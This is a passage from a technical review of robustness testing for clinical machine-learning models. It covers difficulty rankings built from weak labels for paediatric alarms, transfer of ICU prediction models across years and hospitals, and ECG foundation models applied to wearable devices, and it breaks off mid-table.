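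Functions that differ only in a threshold tend to vote together, so counting each one separately exaggerates how much they agree. The software therefore links any two functions whose votes have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. It then finds the maximal cliques, which are groups of functions that are all linked to each other and that no other function can join. It keeps the function that belongs to the most cliques, removes all others that share a clique with it, and moves on to the next remaining function. The method needs at least three functions to remain.

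This pruning can discard useful functions, because accurate functions agree with each other even when their errors are independent. Suppose two such functions always vote and are each right 90% of the time. If the two classes are equally common, the correlation between the votes is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so the software would remove one of them.

The next step combines the remaining votes into one label, called a weak label, and a confidence in it. Using such labels in place of careful hand labelling is called weak supervision. A majority vote gives every function the same weight. The alternative, a program called Snorkel, estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Ratner, Bach, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Snorkel* that it came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-labelled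 training sets, but their public test data were text and images.

Pugh and colleagues found that the confidence was usually too high, and it also ignores how many functions voted. They therefore treat each vote as a trial that succeeds if the vote is right, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For *n* votes and *s* successes, the lower end of the 95% interval is

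θ = B(0.025; *s*, *n* − *s* + 1)

where B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has a share *q* of its probability. If 3 of 3 functions vote for the same label, the lower bound is about 0.29. If 9 of 10 do, it is about 0.56, so the larger vote ranks as more certain although it is not unanimous.

The paper's own values differ because it does not count votes directly. It sets *s* to *n* times the confidence, which for two labels with total weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ is the softmax

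e^*W*₁ / (e^*W*₁ + e^*W*₂)

With a weight of 1 per vote, the lower bounds become about 0.26 for 3 of 3 and 0.69 for 9 of 10. The softmax depends on the vote margin instead of the share of votes. If all 62 functions are in use and vote 30 to 22, with the rest abstaining, the confidence is 0.9997, the same as for a vote of 8 to 0. The lower bound is 0.93, whereas counting the votes would give 0.43. Without pruning, an alarm on which the functions seriously conflict can therefore rank among the easiest.

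There is also no reason to expect the interval to contain the true confidence 95% of the time. Clopper–Pearson assumes independent trials with the same chance of success and a known number of successes, but the functions differ in accuracy and nobody knows which votes were right. The interval does penalise labels that rest on few votes. If votes are simply counted, an alarm with a single vote has a lower bound of 0.025, while one on which ten functions split evenly has 0.19, so the single-vote alarm ranks as harder. The lowest ranks therefore include both alarms on which the functions disagree and alarms on which hardly any of them vote.

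Finally, the software sorts the cases from the highest lower bound to the lowest and builds ten nested datasets. The first contains the top 10% of cases, the second the top 20%, and so on up to the tenth, which contains all of them. The hardest dataset is therefore the whole collection, and no dataset contains only hard cases. For example, if the weak labels are right for 90% of the cases in the ninth dataset and 50% of the cases added in the tenth, their accuracy falls only from 0.90 to 0.86.

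### How often the ranking was valid

If the ranking works, the weak labels should become less accurate from one dataset to the next. Pugh and colleagues checked this against true labels using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

Here *N* is the number of datasets, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between a dataset's place in the sequence and its rank by accuracy, with the lowest accuracy ranked first. A ρ of −1 means that accuracy falls at every step, and +1 means that it always rises. The formula printed in the paper lacks the "1 −", so it could never give a negative value. The reported coefficients go down to −1.000, so they must come from the correct version. Pugh and colleagues call an ordering valid if ρ is negative and its p-value is at most 0.05.

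They tested the method on nine datasets. Five consist of alarms from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where researchers had filmed 551 hours of care for 100 children in 2014 and 2015 and used the video to judge each alarm. A sixth uses written reports to label medical images. The other three are not medical. The table gives ρ for the full method, with "no" where the ordering was not valid.

| Data | Cases checked | Labelling functions | Majority vote | Snorkel |
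|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low heart rate | 79 | 62 | −0.730 | 0.595 (no) |
| High heart rate | 1,315 | 62 | −1.000 | −0.806 |
| Low breathing rate | 312 | 62 | −0.891 | −0.806 |
| High breathing rate | 574 | 62 | −0.952 | −0.455 (no) |
| Low oxygen | 3,265 | 62 | 0.188 (no) | −0.612 (no) |
| Medical images | 754 | 18 | −0.782 | −0.806 |
| Tweets about weather | 100 | 103 | −0.976 | −0.976 |
| Book recommendations | 50,530 | 5 | −0.321 (no) | −0.539 (no) |
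| Spam | 250 | 9 | −0.767 | −0.656 |

The ordering was valid in 12 of the 18 combinations, but in only 6 of the 10 that involve time series. Neither way of combining votes worked for low-oxygen alarms, the largest set, probably in part because the labels were poor. Park, Pugh and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop*, found that the labels from the clinicians' functions were right for 63.0% of these alarms by majority vote and 46.7% with Snorkel. Since 81% of the alarms were suppressible, labeling every alarm suppressible would have been more accurate than either method.

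But poor labels do not explain everything. When Pugh and colleagues kept all 62 functions and sorted the low-oxygen alarms by Snorkel's plain confidence, the ordering was almost perfect (ρ = −0.988). Either pruning the functions or sorting by the lower bound alone made the ordering invalid.

They included these simpler versions to test whether each step was necessary. The next table shows how many of the 18 combinations had each result. "Backwards" means that the weak labels became significantly more accurate in the supposedly harder datasets.

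| Sorted by | Functions | Valid | Backwards | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | All | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence | Pruned | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower bound | All | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower bound | Pruned | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The full method, in the last row, was the only one that never ordered the data backwards, so Pugh and colleagues consider it more reliable. A backwards order is worse than none because it would lead a user to treat easy cases as hard. However, five of the six backwards results come from high-heart-rate alarms and the sixth from low-oxygen alarms. For high heart rate, sorting by plain confidence with all the functions gave +0.82 by majority vote and +0.96 with Snorkel. Only 3% of those alarms were suppressible, but most of the functions can only vote "suppressible". Groups of similar functions may therefore have outvoted the right answer and made the wrong one look certain,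 which pruning would make less likely. The case for the full method thus depends heavily on one type of alarm in one group of children.

The p-values overstate the evidence for all four versions because they assume ten independent observations, but each dataset contains the one before it. Even in a random order, if the weak labels are unusually accurate in the first tenth of the cases, accuracy will tend to fall towards the average as the datasets grow. Chance would produce significant trends far more than 5% of the time. The direction of the trends is better evidence. For the full method, 16 of the 18 coefficients are negative, compared with about half under random ordering. This is still weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the two ways of combining votes use the same cases and functions.

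A hospital that used the method as intended, without true labels, could not tell whether its sequence was valid. Pugh and colleagues call this an open problem and recommend collecting more cases and writing more and better functions. More cases may not be enough, since the two collections with the most cases to check, book recommendations and low-oxygen alarms, are the two without any valid sequence. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (An and Dasgupta, 2024) shows that probabilistic ways of combining weak labels, including Snorkel's, can fail to converge on the right answer as the data grow.

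### Agreement with weak labels as a test of robustness

These results concern the ranking, and the paper does not test any model's robustness. To test a model, a user would run it on the ten datasets and measure how often it agrees with the weak labels. Pugh and colleagues expect a robust model to agree less as difficulty rises, because it still classifies the hard cases correctly, while the weak labels for those cases are often wrong.

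A model that fails on hard cases would show much the same drop in agreement with weak labels as a model that gets them right. Suppose the weak labels are right for 95% of easy alarms and 60% of hard ones. A perfect model would agree with them at those same rates. A model that is perfect on easy alarms but guesses on hard ones would agree on 95% and 50%. A user who took a steeper drop as a sign of greater robustness would therefore choose the model that guesses.

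If there are two classes, and the model and the weak labels make their errors independently, then

agreement = *a* · *q* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *q* that of the weak labels. When *q* falls, agreement falls for any model with a constant accuracy above 0.5. A model that is right only 70% of the time, on easy and hard alarms alike, drops from 68% agreement to 54% and passes the test.

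The test can detect a model that has learned the clinicians' mistakes along with their rules, because such a model's agreement stays close to 100%. This makes the test useful for checking networks trained on weak labels.

A user who knows *q* could solve the equation for the model's accuracy, but the answer is very sensitive to *q* on hard cases. For example, an agreement of 55% means the model is right 75% of the time if *q* is 0.60, and all of the time if *q* is 0.55. Asking clinicians to label a few hundred of the lowest-ranked alarms would be simpler and measure the model's accuracy on them directly.

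The same group had earlier used alarms from the opposite end of the ranking, those with the most confident weak labels. In *High-Confidence Data Programming for Evaluating Suppression of Physiological Alarms* and the 2022 paper that extended it, Pugh and colleagues used only these alarms to estimate a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of each class that it labels correctly. They then added a margin for wrong labels and small samples, which turned each estimate into a range. The classifiers were simple thresholds on one vital sign, and the ranges almost always contained the true values.

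The proof assumes that a classifier performs about as well on the confidently labelled alarms as on alarms in general. If the average confidence is 95%, the assumption allows the two performance rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points. A classifier that does much worse on hard cases can violate this assumption, which would make its estimated performance too high. A threshold on one vital sign may be less prone to this than a deep network, so the good results for thresholds may not extend to deep networks.

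In a later dissertation, *Weakly-Supervised Evaluation of Medical AI Systems*, Pugh (2024) applied the ordered datasets to artificial alarm-suppression systems designed to have different levels of accuracy. This goes beyond the 2023 paper by examining how the trend responds to systems of known quality. The check is still limited because the designer of an artificial system decides where its errors fall, while a trained network's errors may cluster on the hard cases. The dissertation appears to be the only direct follow-up, and no published study seems to have tested a trained clinical network with this method.

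### Hard cases and shifted cases

A case can be hard without any distribution shift. When a restless child's oxygen reading drops, staff may be unable to tell a loose sensor from a real fall in oxygen, no matter how many such alarms the training data contain. Better sensors or more information about the patient would help, but training data from more hospitals might not.

A shifted case can also be easy for people. A cardiologist may have no trouble reading an ECG from a new device that a network trained on the old device misclassifies. Ranking by label uncertainty would place this recording among the easy cases, so a user who checked only the hard cases would miss the error.

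The labelling functions can also fail after a shift. One function marks an alarm as not suppressible if the heart rate stays above 220 for more than ten seconds. That threshold may suit small children, but on an adult ward the function would abstain for many patients in danger, and other rules written for children might give confident but wrong answers. A ranking at a new hospital therefore depends on both how well the rules transfer and how hard the cases are. Pugh and colleagues suggest running their test on patients with different demographics to look for bias in a model, but a difference between groups could come from the rules instead of the model.

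The worst-case method of Subbaswamy and colleagues also selects difficult cases from existing records, but it uses the model's expected errors and requires known outcomes. It can therefore find weaknesses specific to that model, which a ranking by label uncertainty cannot. Neither method can select kinds of patients missing from the records.

A hospital could instead find unusual inputs with an outlier detector, which compares a new record's features with those of the training data. Pugh and colleagues mention this approach but leave it for future work. It is closer to a test for distribution shift, although an unusual record is not necessarily difficult.

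### Disagreement between experts

Pugh and colleagues note that researchers could also measure difficulty by having several people label each case and recording how often they disagree. Experts can use observations that are hard to write as rules. For example, clinicians often ignore an alarm because the child is kicking or moving, which the labelling functions don't take into account. Disagreement between experts is also easier to interpret than a low Clopper–Pearson bound, because it can't result from a lack of applicable rules.

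Two or three clinicians are too few to identify hard cases reliably. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alarms are hard, and three clinicians independently label them all, each with 70% accuracy on the hard alarms and 95% on the rest. They will disagree on about 63 of the hard alarms and 128 of the easy ones, so two-thirds of the disputed alarms will be easy. They will agree on the other 37 hard alarms, but will be wrong on about three of those. More clinicians would separate the groups better, but weak supervision was meant to avoid that much expert labeling.

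Expert disagreement also makes models harder to score. If specialists remain divided after discussing a case, there may be no correct answer to compare with the model's. A fairer test then is whether the model gives an intermediate probability or passes the case to a doctor.

Park and colleagues reduced the amount of labelling experts had to do, though they wanted better labels rather than hard cases. Their software groups alarms by dynamic time warping distance, has a clinician label one representative alarm per group, and applies that label to the rest. Repeating this from different random starting points gives several votes for each alarm. With 54 labelled alarms, the accuracy of the labels for low-oxygen alarms rose from 63.0% to 80.7% by majority vote, and from 46.7% to 74.6% with Snorkel. Calling every alarm suppressible would be about as accurate as the better of these results.

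Large language models could replace some of the human labellers. Lang (2025), in an MIT thesis, describes using them as "synthetic annotators" in weak supervision. But if the language model and the clinical model being tested learned from similar records, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would hide errors that the test should find.

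## Retrospective tests of hospital-record models across years and hospitals

Attacks, simulated faults and rankings by difficulty each isolate one kind of problem, but when a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, treatments, testing routines and record software change at once. Researchers can estimate the combined effect by training a model on existing records from one period or hospital and testing it on records from another.

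### Measuring the cost of a move

The simplest measure is the fall in AUROC from source to target, but it can be misleading because outcomes at some hospitals are harder for any model to predict. For example, suppose a model scores 0.85 at its own hospital and 0.78 at a new one. If a model trained at the new hospital scores 0.79 there, the transferred model is only 0.01 worse than the local one, but if the local model scores 0.87, the gap is 0.09.

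Jeanselme and colleagues call the performance gap between the local model and the imported one the transfer loss. This measure can also mislead, because a hospital with few records may train a poor local model, which makes the imported one look good. They therefore cut the larger training set to the size of the smaller one before comparing the models.

Testing a model across years requires real dates, which public databases hide. MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so researchers usually pooled all the years and split the patients at random. A model tested this way has learned from patients treated at the same time as its test patients, but a model in use can only learn from earlier patients.

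### Later years at the same hospital

In 2008 the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true year of each stay and measured how the change affected four types of model. They used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict death in intensive care. For each year from 2003 onwards, they trained on all earlier years and tested on that year.

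The models received either 181 raw variables, as the record system labelled them, or 68 groups that experts had formed by clinical meaning. Heart rate, for example, was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision, which replaced CareVue in 2008. A model using raw variables therefore lost its heart-rate input that year, and the new item had been empty throughout its training data. The grouped version put both items in the same column.

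The table shows the AUROC averaged over the test years, and the largest fall from the 2003 level in any later year.

| Model | Average, raw | Average, grouped | Largest fall, raw | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

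Grouping the variables helped every model, but the deep networks still did worse than the simpler models on future years. A random split would have hidden most of this gap, because with grouped variables and randomly mixed years, the LSTM scored 0.84 and the random forest 0.86. On future years, the LSTM averaged 0.77 and the random forest 0.85. Small training sets in the early years may explain part of the LSTM's weakness.

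Yearly retraining on raw variables did not quickly restore performance, probably because old records still outnumbered new ones. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of MetaVision data. Automatically grouping variables by their written descriptions helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but not the LSTM or the random forest.

Most of this failure came from changed database labels, since the hospital was still measuring heart rates. Engineers would normally reconnect a model's inputs before using it on a new record system. The raw results show what happens if nobody does, and suggest what could happen if engineers missed some of the inputs.

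A later test at the same hospital found no fall in AUROC. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.861 on held-out MIMIC-III patients and 0.864 on MIMIC-IV patients from roughly 2014 to 2019. They chose this period so that no patient appeared in both sets.

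Differences in how the data were chosen and prepared explain much of the contrast with Nestor and colleagues' 2019 results. Yeo and colleagues matched variables between the databases, so that 132 of the model's 135 inputs were available for the later patients, and converted the new values using cut-offs from the old data. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, so their training set already contained about four years of MetaVision records and included the change of system, which Nestor and colleagues had placed between training and test. The two studies also predicted slightly different outcomes from different lengths of record, so their figures are not directly comparable.

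The transformer design probably contributes little to this stability, because other designs are also stable at this hospital. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) trained a graph neural network, which represents a hospital stay as linked points, one for each variable, on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2016. They tested it on other patients from those years, then on patients from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. Its AUROC stayed between 0.878 and 0.900, and boosted trees scored about 0.01 higher. All of these patients were treated after the hospital changed its record system.

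A stable AUROC can hide changes. Yeo and colleagues did not report results from a locally trained model on the same later patients, so a transfer loss could have gone unnoticed if those patients were easier to rank. They also did not report calibration for the transfer. Their main aim was to explain what the transformer had learned, so they broke its internal activity into 1,280 recurring patterns. Of these, 26 were never active for MIMIC-III patients, compared with 440 for the later patients. For the later patients, the network evidently did not use everything it had learned, even though its ranking was as good as before.

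### From one hospital to others

The same graph network scored 0.809 when Uddin and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to 54,696 patients at 205 eICU hospitals. Pike's models, which used summary features, scored a similar 0.819 on nearly the same hospitals. The network lost much of its accuracy in the move, but it could still be more useful than an existing tool. On patients who also had a prediction from APACHE IVa, a standard severity score, the average of five copies of the network scored 0.825, compared with 0.788 for APACHE IVa. The network had an advantage in this comparison because it used 48 hours of data, while APACHE IVa used 24.

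The way inputs were represented affected the network's performance more at the eICU hospitals than in Boston. An earlier version scaled all the variables together and did not identify them, so the network could distinguish heart rate from oxygen saturation only by the range of the values. That version scored 0.846 on the latest Boston patients, 0.05 below the revised version's 0.896, and 0.699 at the eICU hospitals, 0.11 below the revised version's 0.809. Uddin and colleagues added the variable's identity and separate scaling at the same time, so their experiment does not show which of the two helped.

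A larger model trained on one hospital's records can still perform poorly at other hospitals. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a network pretrained on MIMIC-IV that averaged an AUROC of about 0.65 on external datasets before any retraining on them.

The most detailed test in both directions is *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026). Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. The team trained a four-layer LSTM, which updates its prediction every hour, on 40,248 admissions in Boston (MIMIC-III), on 17,902 in Amsterdam (AmsterdamUMCdb), or on both. The table shows the AUROC on held-out admissions in each city.

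| Trained on | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.765 |
| Amsterdam | 0.595 | 0.885 |
| Both | 0.746 | 0.844 |

The transfer loss was 0.120 for the Boston model in Amsterdam and 0.235 for the Amsterdam model in Boston. The Boston model's performance fell by only about 0.065 between Boston and Amsterdam, less than its transfer loss, because septic shock was easier to predict in Amsterdam. These results show that the Boston model generalised better, although Tan and colleagues write the opposite in their discussion. One likely reason the Amsterdam model did worse is that Amsterdam had only about a tenth as many patients with septic shock.

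The losses in Boston may be overstated because the score of 0.83 for training on Boston data alone comes from the original 2019 paper on the model, not from the new experiment. Training on both cities gave only 0.746 in Boston, even though it included all the Boston training data. The new software might therefore have scored below 0.83 with Boston data alone, which would make the true transfer loss smaller than 0.235.

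The "external" tests also used some information from the hospital being tested. Tan and colleagues standardised each hospital's measurements with that hospital's own averages and spreads, and filled gaps with its own averages. A new hospital could do the same only after collecting enough records. Standardising this way can remove harmless differences between devices, but also real differences between patients. If one hospital's patients have higher heart rates because they are sicker, standardising gives both hospitals the same average.

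A model trained on data from both hospitals did better than one imported from the other city, but in each city it did worse than the reported local model. On the two test sets combined, its AUROC was 0.860, higher than in either city alone. The combined score can be higher because AUROC compares pairs of positive and negative hours, and the combined set includes pairs from different cities. Positive labels covered 8.82% of hours in Boston and 0.55% in Amsterdam, so just over half of the pairs match a positive hour in Boston with a negative one in Amsterdam. A model can rank many of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital, which does not help a doctor in either city.

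The predicted probabilities also transferred badly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In Amsterdam, the Boston model scored 0.146 and the local model scored 0.006. Always predicting zero risk would score about 0.006 there, so the Boston model's probabilities were far too high. In Boston, always predicting zero risk would score 0.088. The Amsterdam model scored 0.087 there, better than the Boston model's 0.094, although it could hardly rank patients by risk. A good Brier score at a new hospital may therefore mean only that a model predicts low risk for everyone.

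The alert thresholds would not have transferred either. Tan and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test from that test's results. For the Boston model, it was 0.274 in Boston and 0.432 in Amsterdam. With the higher threshold, the model caught 90% of positive cases in Amsterdam, but only 1.3% of its alerts were correct, compared with 2.1% for the local model. Keeping the Boston threshold in Amsterdam would have produced even more alerts.

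Tan and colleagues shuffled one variable's values at a time and measured how far the AUROC fell, to find out which inputs the LSTM relied on. The most important variables differed between the cities, and each local model relied on measurements that its own hospital took often. When a model was applied to the other city's data, the laboratory results became less useful or even misleading. Breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale partly made up for this. The model trained on both cities spread its reliance over more variables, and relied more on vital signs and blood gases than on other laboratory results.

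### Causes of the loss

Differences between record systems can cause errors even when the variables have the same names. Uddin and colleagues found that some eICU hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in milligrams per decilitre and others in milligrams per litre, although both were labelled with the same unit. Without a correction, some of a model's inputs would be ten times too high or too low. Nurses' charts also stored each temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Such problems are easy to fix once noticed, and they are unrelated to how sick the patients are.

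A hospital's testing habits determine which inputs a model receives. Blood urea, a marker of kidney function, was missing for 0.5% of the Boston data and 86.5% of the Amsterdam data. Tan and colleagues attribute this to differences in laboratory practice or in what the database contains. Their software carried the last result forward or, if there was none, inserted the average. A model that had learned to use urea in Boston therefore received a constant value for it in most of the Amsterdam data.

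Clinicians' testing habits also affect what the presence of a test means. Jeanselme and colleagues studied this "clinical presence shift" in 31,692 MIMIC-III patients, using 21 laboratory tests from the first day of intensive care. Patients with good outcomes had fewer types of test if they were admitted at a weekend rather than on a weekday. A model trained on weekday patients might therefore misread a short list of tests at a weekend. The researchers trained seven types of neural network on weekday patients and seven on weekend patients, and tested all of them on the same weekend patients.

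Their results give clearer support for using the observation process to improve predictions than for using it to protect against shift. Networks that ignored the timing of tests generally ranked weekend patients less well, but their transfer losses in concordance index were 0.015 or 0.016, in the middle of the range. GRU-D, which builds timing into its memory, had the largest loss, at 0.020. The network that also predicts the next tests and a plain LSTM that receives the timing as an input had the smallest, at 0.011 each.

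All these losses are close to what chance alone would produce. Jeanselme and colleagues define transfer loss as an absolute difference, so random variation does not cancel out in the average. If two models were equally good and the difference between them varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.014, the average loss would still be 0.011. Weekend patients also have worse outcomes, so the experiment does not isolate a change in testing habits. The formal account of the shift is more persuasive than this experiment.

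Pike's results provide stronger evidence that testing habits matter between hospitals. When Pike gave each eICU hospital equal weight, adding measurement-timing features made the Boston models significantly worse. These features helped at only 48% of hospitals, whereas physiological trends helped at 76%. The timing features still gave no clear benefit at the eICU hospitals after Pike nearly quadrupled the training set by adding the later Boston patients. His models trained on many hospitals did benefit from timing, so the variety of routines in the training data seems to matter more than the number of patients.

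Treatment can mislead a model in a similar way, because it reflects what doctors already suspect. The septic shock model uses antibiotic treatment as an input. Most patients in both cities received antibiotics within hours of admission, but more of the Boston patients started late, and some had started before they reached intensive care. If one hospital gives antibiotics to nearly everyone on arrival and another waits for signs of infection, the same entry in the record reflects a routine precaution at the first and suspected infection at the second. Tan and colleagues found that antibiotics became more important in the model trained on both cities when they tested it in Amsterdam, but they did not test how much of the transfer loss came from antibiotic policy.

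The mix of patients matters even if doctors test and treat everyone in the same way. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) trains a generative model on the training hospitals' patients and uses it to score how much each patient at a new hospital differs from them. Prediction error rose with this score at every hospital tested, more steeply at some than at others. A model that looks unsuitable for a new hospital may therefore still work for patients there who resemble the training patients. But unusual patients may be hard for any model to predict, including one trained at the new hospital, so higher error alone does not prove that the model transferred badly.

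Finally, the meaning of the outcome label can change. Death is nearly the same event everywhere, but the label "septic shock" depends on what staff do and write down. Tan and colleagues required a diagnosis code or clinical note indicating infection, and a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg despite adequate fluids. The software counted fluids as adequate if the patient received at least 20 millilitres per kilogram within 24 hours or 1,200 millilitres in total. Two equally sick patients could therefore receive different labels if one hospital gave 1,000 millilitres and the other 1,300.

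Positive labels were 16 times as common per hour in Boston as in Amsterdam. Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain all of that, so part of the apparent loss in accuracy may reflect differences in what counted as a positive label. This may be one reason why the mortality models kept more of their accuracy in new hospitals than the septic shock model did, although the studies also differ in countries, methods and patients.

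Unlike the experiments with simulated faults, none of these studies changes one cause at a time. Tan and colleagues could have removed urea from the Boston records to measure how much of the loss it explains. Without such experiments, a difference between two hospitals' data is only a possible cause.

### Limits of existing records

In a retrospective test, the model's predictions don't affect care. If it predicts septic shock at hour 10 and the records show shock at hour 22, the prediction counts as a success with 12 hours' warning. Had the model been in use, a nurse might have responded to the alert with fluids and prevented the shock, and the alert would then have looked like a false alarm. Staff might also have ignored the alert or already known about the risk. Only studies of alerts in use, such as those from the sepsis systems that some hospitals run, can measure these effects.

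Warning time can also mislead, because a model that raises an alert for nearly everyone on arrival will seem to give early warnings. Tan and colleagues measured warning time from the first positive prediction in patients who later developed shock. In Boston, the median was 35 hours for both the model trained on the two cities (AUROC 0.746) and the Amsterdam model (AUROC 0.595).

Existing records also contain facts that nobody knew when a prediction would have been made. An earlier version of the graph network received the total length of the intensive care stay, which is known only when the patient leaves. Uddin and colleagues found the error and removed that input. They also excluded diagnosis codes, because hospitals usually assign them at discharge. Tan and colleagues gave the septic shock model such codes, which could reveal an infection that doctors had not yet discovered. The codes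 contributed little to its predictions, so the effect was probably small, but a live system could not have used them.

Researchers also remove many of the differences between hospitals by hand before testing. Pike reviewed the database tables, matched definitions and units, and left out the Glasgow Coma Scale and ventilation status because he could not make them comparable. Uddin and colleagues kept only one reading per hour from the eICU monitors, which record every five minutes, to match the Boston charts. This is sensible if the aim is to study medicine instead of software, but the results describe a model after expert preparation, and it may perform worse at a hospital that installs it with less care. Leaving out a variable also changes the model, so the version that passes the test may not be the one a hospital would want to use.

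The evidence comes from few places. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026), a systematic review, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three. Several of the studies trained on one public database and tested on another, most often MIMIC and eICU. Even a collection with a different name may not be independent. PhysioNet 2012, one of the outside collections in *PULSE-ICU*, comes from the same Boston hospital as the model's training data. Pike tested at 204 eICU hospitals and Uddin and colleagues at 205, so their similar results largely describe the same patients, treated in 2014 and 2015.

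## Tests of heart-tracing models across devices and populations

An ECG model depends on the device that records the signal, though not on which blood tests a hospital orders. Watches, handheld recorders and adhesive patches now record many ECGs outside hospitals. Most tests of how well models work on these devices, or in a new country, use pretrained foundation models, which developers fine-tune (train further) on labelled recordings for a particular task.

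### What a watch records

For a hospital ECG, the patient lies still while ten electrodes on the chest and limbs supply the 12 leads. A watch has one electrode against the left wrist and another that the wearer, usually sitting, touches with a right finger. Together they record roughly lead I, the voltage between the two arms. According to *Convolutional neural network (CNN)-enabled electrocardiogram (ECG) analysis*, holding the watch against the lower left abdomen gives roughly lead II.

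One lead shows the heart from only one direction, so it can miss a heart attack that other leads would reveal. *Wearable Electrocardiogram Technologies for the Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndromes* cites a study of 256 patients in which a single watch lead detected only 34% of cases with ST-segment changes. In another study, nine leads recorded with a watch detected 93% of the heart attacks that raise the ST segment.

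Wearables also produce a different signal from hospital machines. *From one to twelve* notes that they typically take at most 250 samples a second, compared with 500 in its hospital data, and that their recordings have added noise from motion, drift and poor electrode contact. *Are Wearable ECG Devices Ready for Hospital at Home Application?* puts this drift, known as baseline wander, at 0.15 to 0.3 Hz, a range that includes the most damaging frequency in *TRACE*'s simulated faults. Wearables usually filter out much of the drift, but with different settings from hospital machines.

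Changing the device affects the recorded height of the waves much more than the rhythm. Kim and Park compared a single-lead watch and a six-lead handheld device with the 12-lead ECG, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. For the height of the main spike, agreement was 0.96 for the handheld device and 0.04 for the watch. Yet the watch gave the right rhythm in 96.9% of recordings, and the handheld device did so in 98.6%. A model that detects atrial fibrillation may therefore work on a watch even if a model that relies on wave heights, such as one that detects thickened heart muscle, does not.

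Doctors also usually have a reason to order a hospital ECG, whereas many watch owners are healthy. A larger share of the same model's alerts will therefore be false among watch owners.

### Hospital lead I as a substitute for a watch

Many models described as wearable use lead I extracted from hospital recordings and have never processed a recording from a wearable device. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) uses such hospital data and acknowledges that it lacks the motion artefacts found in recordings from consumer devices. The review *From wrist to heart* describes the same limitation in a model that measures the QT interval (the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover) and in one that detects high blood pressure.

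HealthDay's *AI can accurately detect left ventricular dysfunction from electrocardiograms* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a 12-lead network that detects a weakly pumping heart, and 0.89 for a separate network trained only on lead I. Lead I therefore contains most of the information needed for this task, at least when a hospital machine records it.

Jang and Lee (2025), in *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG*, trained a model for the same condition on about 151,000 hospital recordings of lead I. Throughout training, they tested it on 2,441 watch recordings, each made within 24 hours of a hospital ECG from the same patient. Performance on the hospital test set rose with performance on the training data, with a correlation of at least 0.89. The correlation between training and watch performance was only 0.69 for Galaxy watches and 0.54 for Apple watches, where performance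 fluctuated. A developer who keeps the version with the best hospital results may therefore not be choosing the best version for a watch, although these correlations do not measure how accurate the model was on the watches.

### Fewer leads without retraining

Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of device transfer in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*. They fine-tuned eight foundation models on 12-lead ECGs, then tested them on one or two of those leads, and finally on recordings from real devices. The transfer was "zero-shot" because the models received no training on device recordings. One device collection contains the 8,528 handheld recordings that Han and colleagues had used for their attack. The other, Icentia11k, supplied 58,657 ten-second extracts from 11,000 people who wore a patch.

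Six of the models need 12 inputs, so the software fills the missing leads with zeros. A seventh, ST-MEM, accepts any number of leads but needs to know which ones they are. The researchers designed the eighth, RELAY, to need neither. It works as follows:

1. A small convolutional network turns each recorded lead into 20 overlapping segments of about 400 milliseconds.
2. The software links every segment to all the others in its lead, and to the segments recorded at the same moment in other leads.
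3. A graph attention network updates each segment with a weighted average of the segments linked to it.
4. The average over all segments feeds the prediction.

If a lead is missing, RELAY just receives fewer segments. It has 7.1 million weights, compared with 97.2 million in the largest of the other models. Its pretraining used 9.2 million ECGs from five countries. For each ECG, the software kept a random selection of one to 12 leads, hid 40% of the segments, and trained the network to predict the type of waveform in each hidden segment.

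The table gives the AUROC averaged over diagnoses. The first three columns use PTB-XL with all 71 labels. The patch's lead matches none of the standard 12, so the patch column averages the results of entering that lead as each standard lead in turn.

| Model | 12 leads | Lead I | Lead II | Handheld device | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-CPC | 0.946 | 0.509 | 0.588 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.939 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
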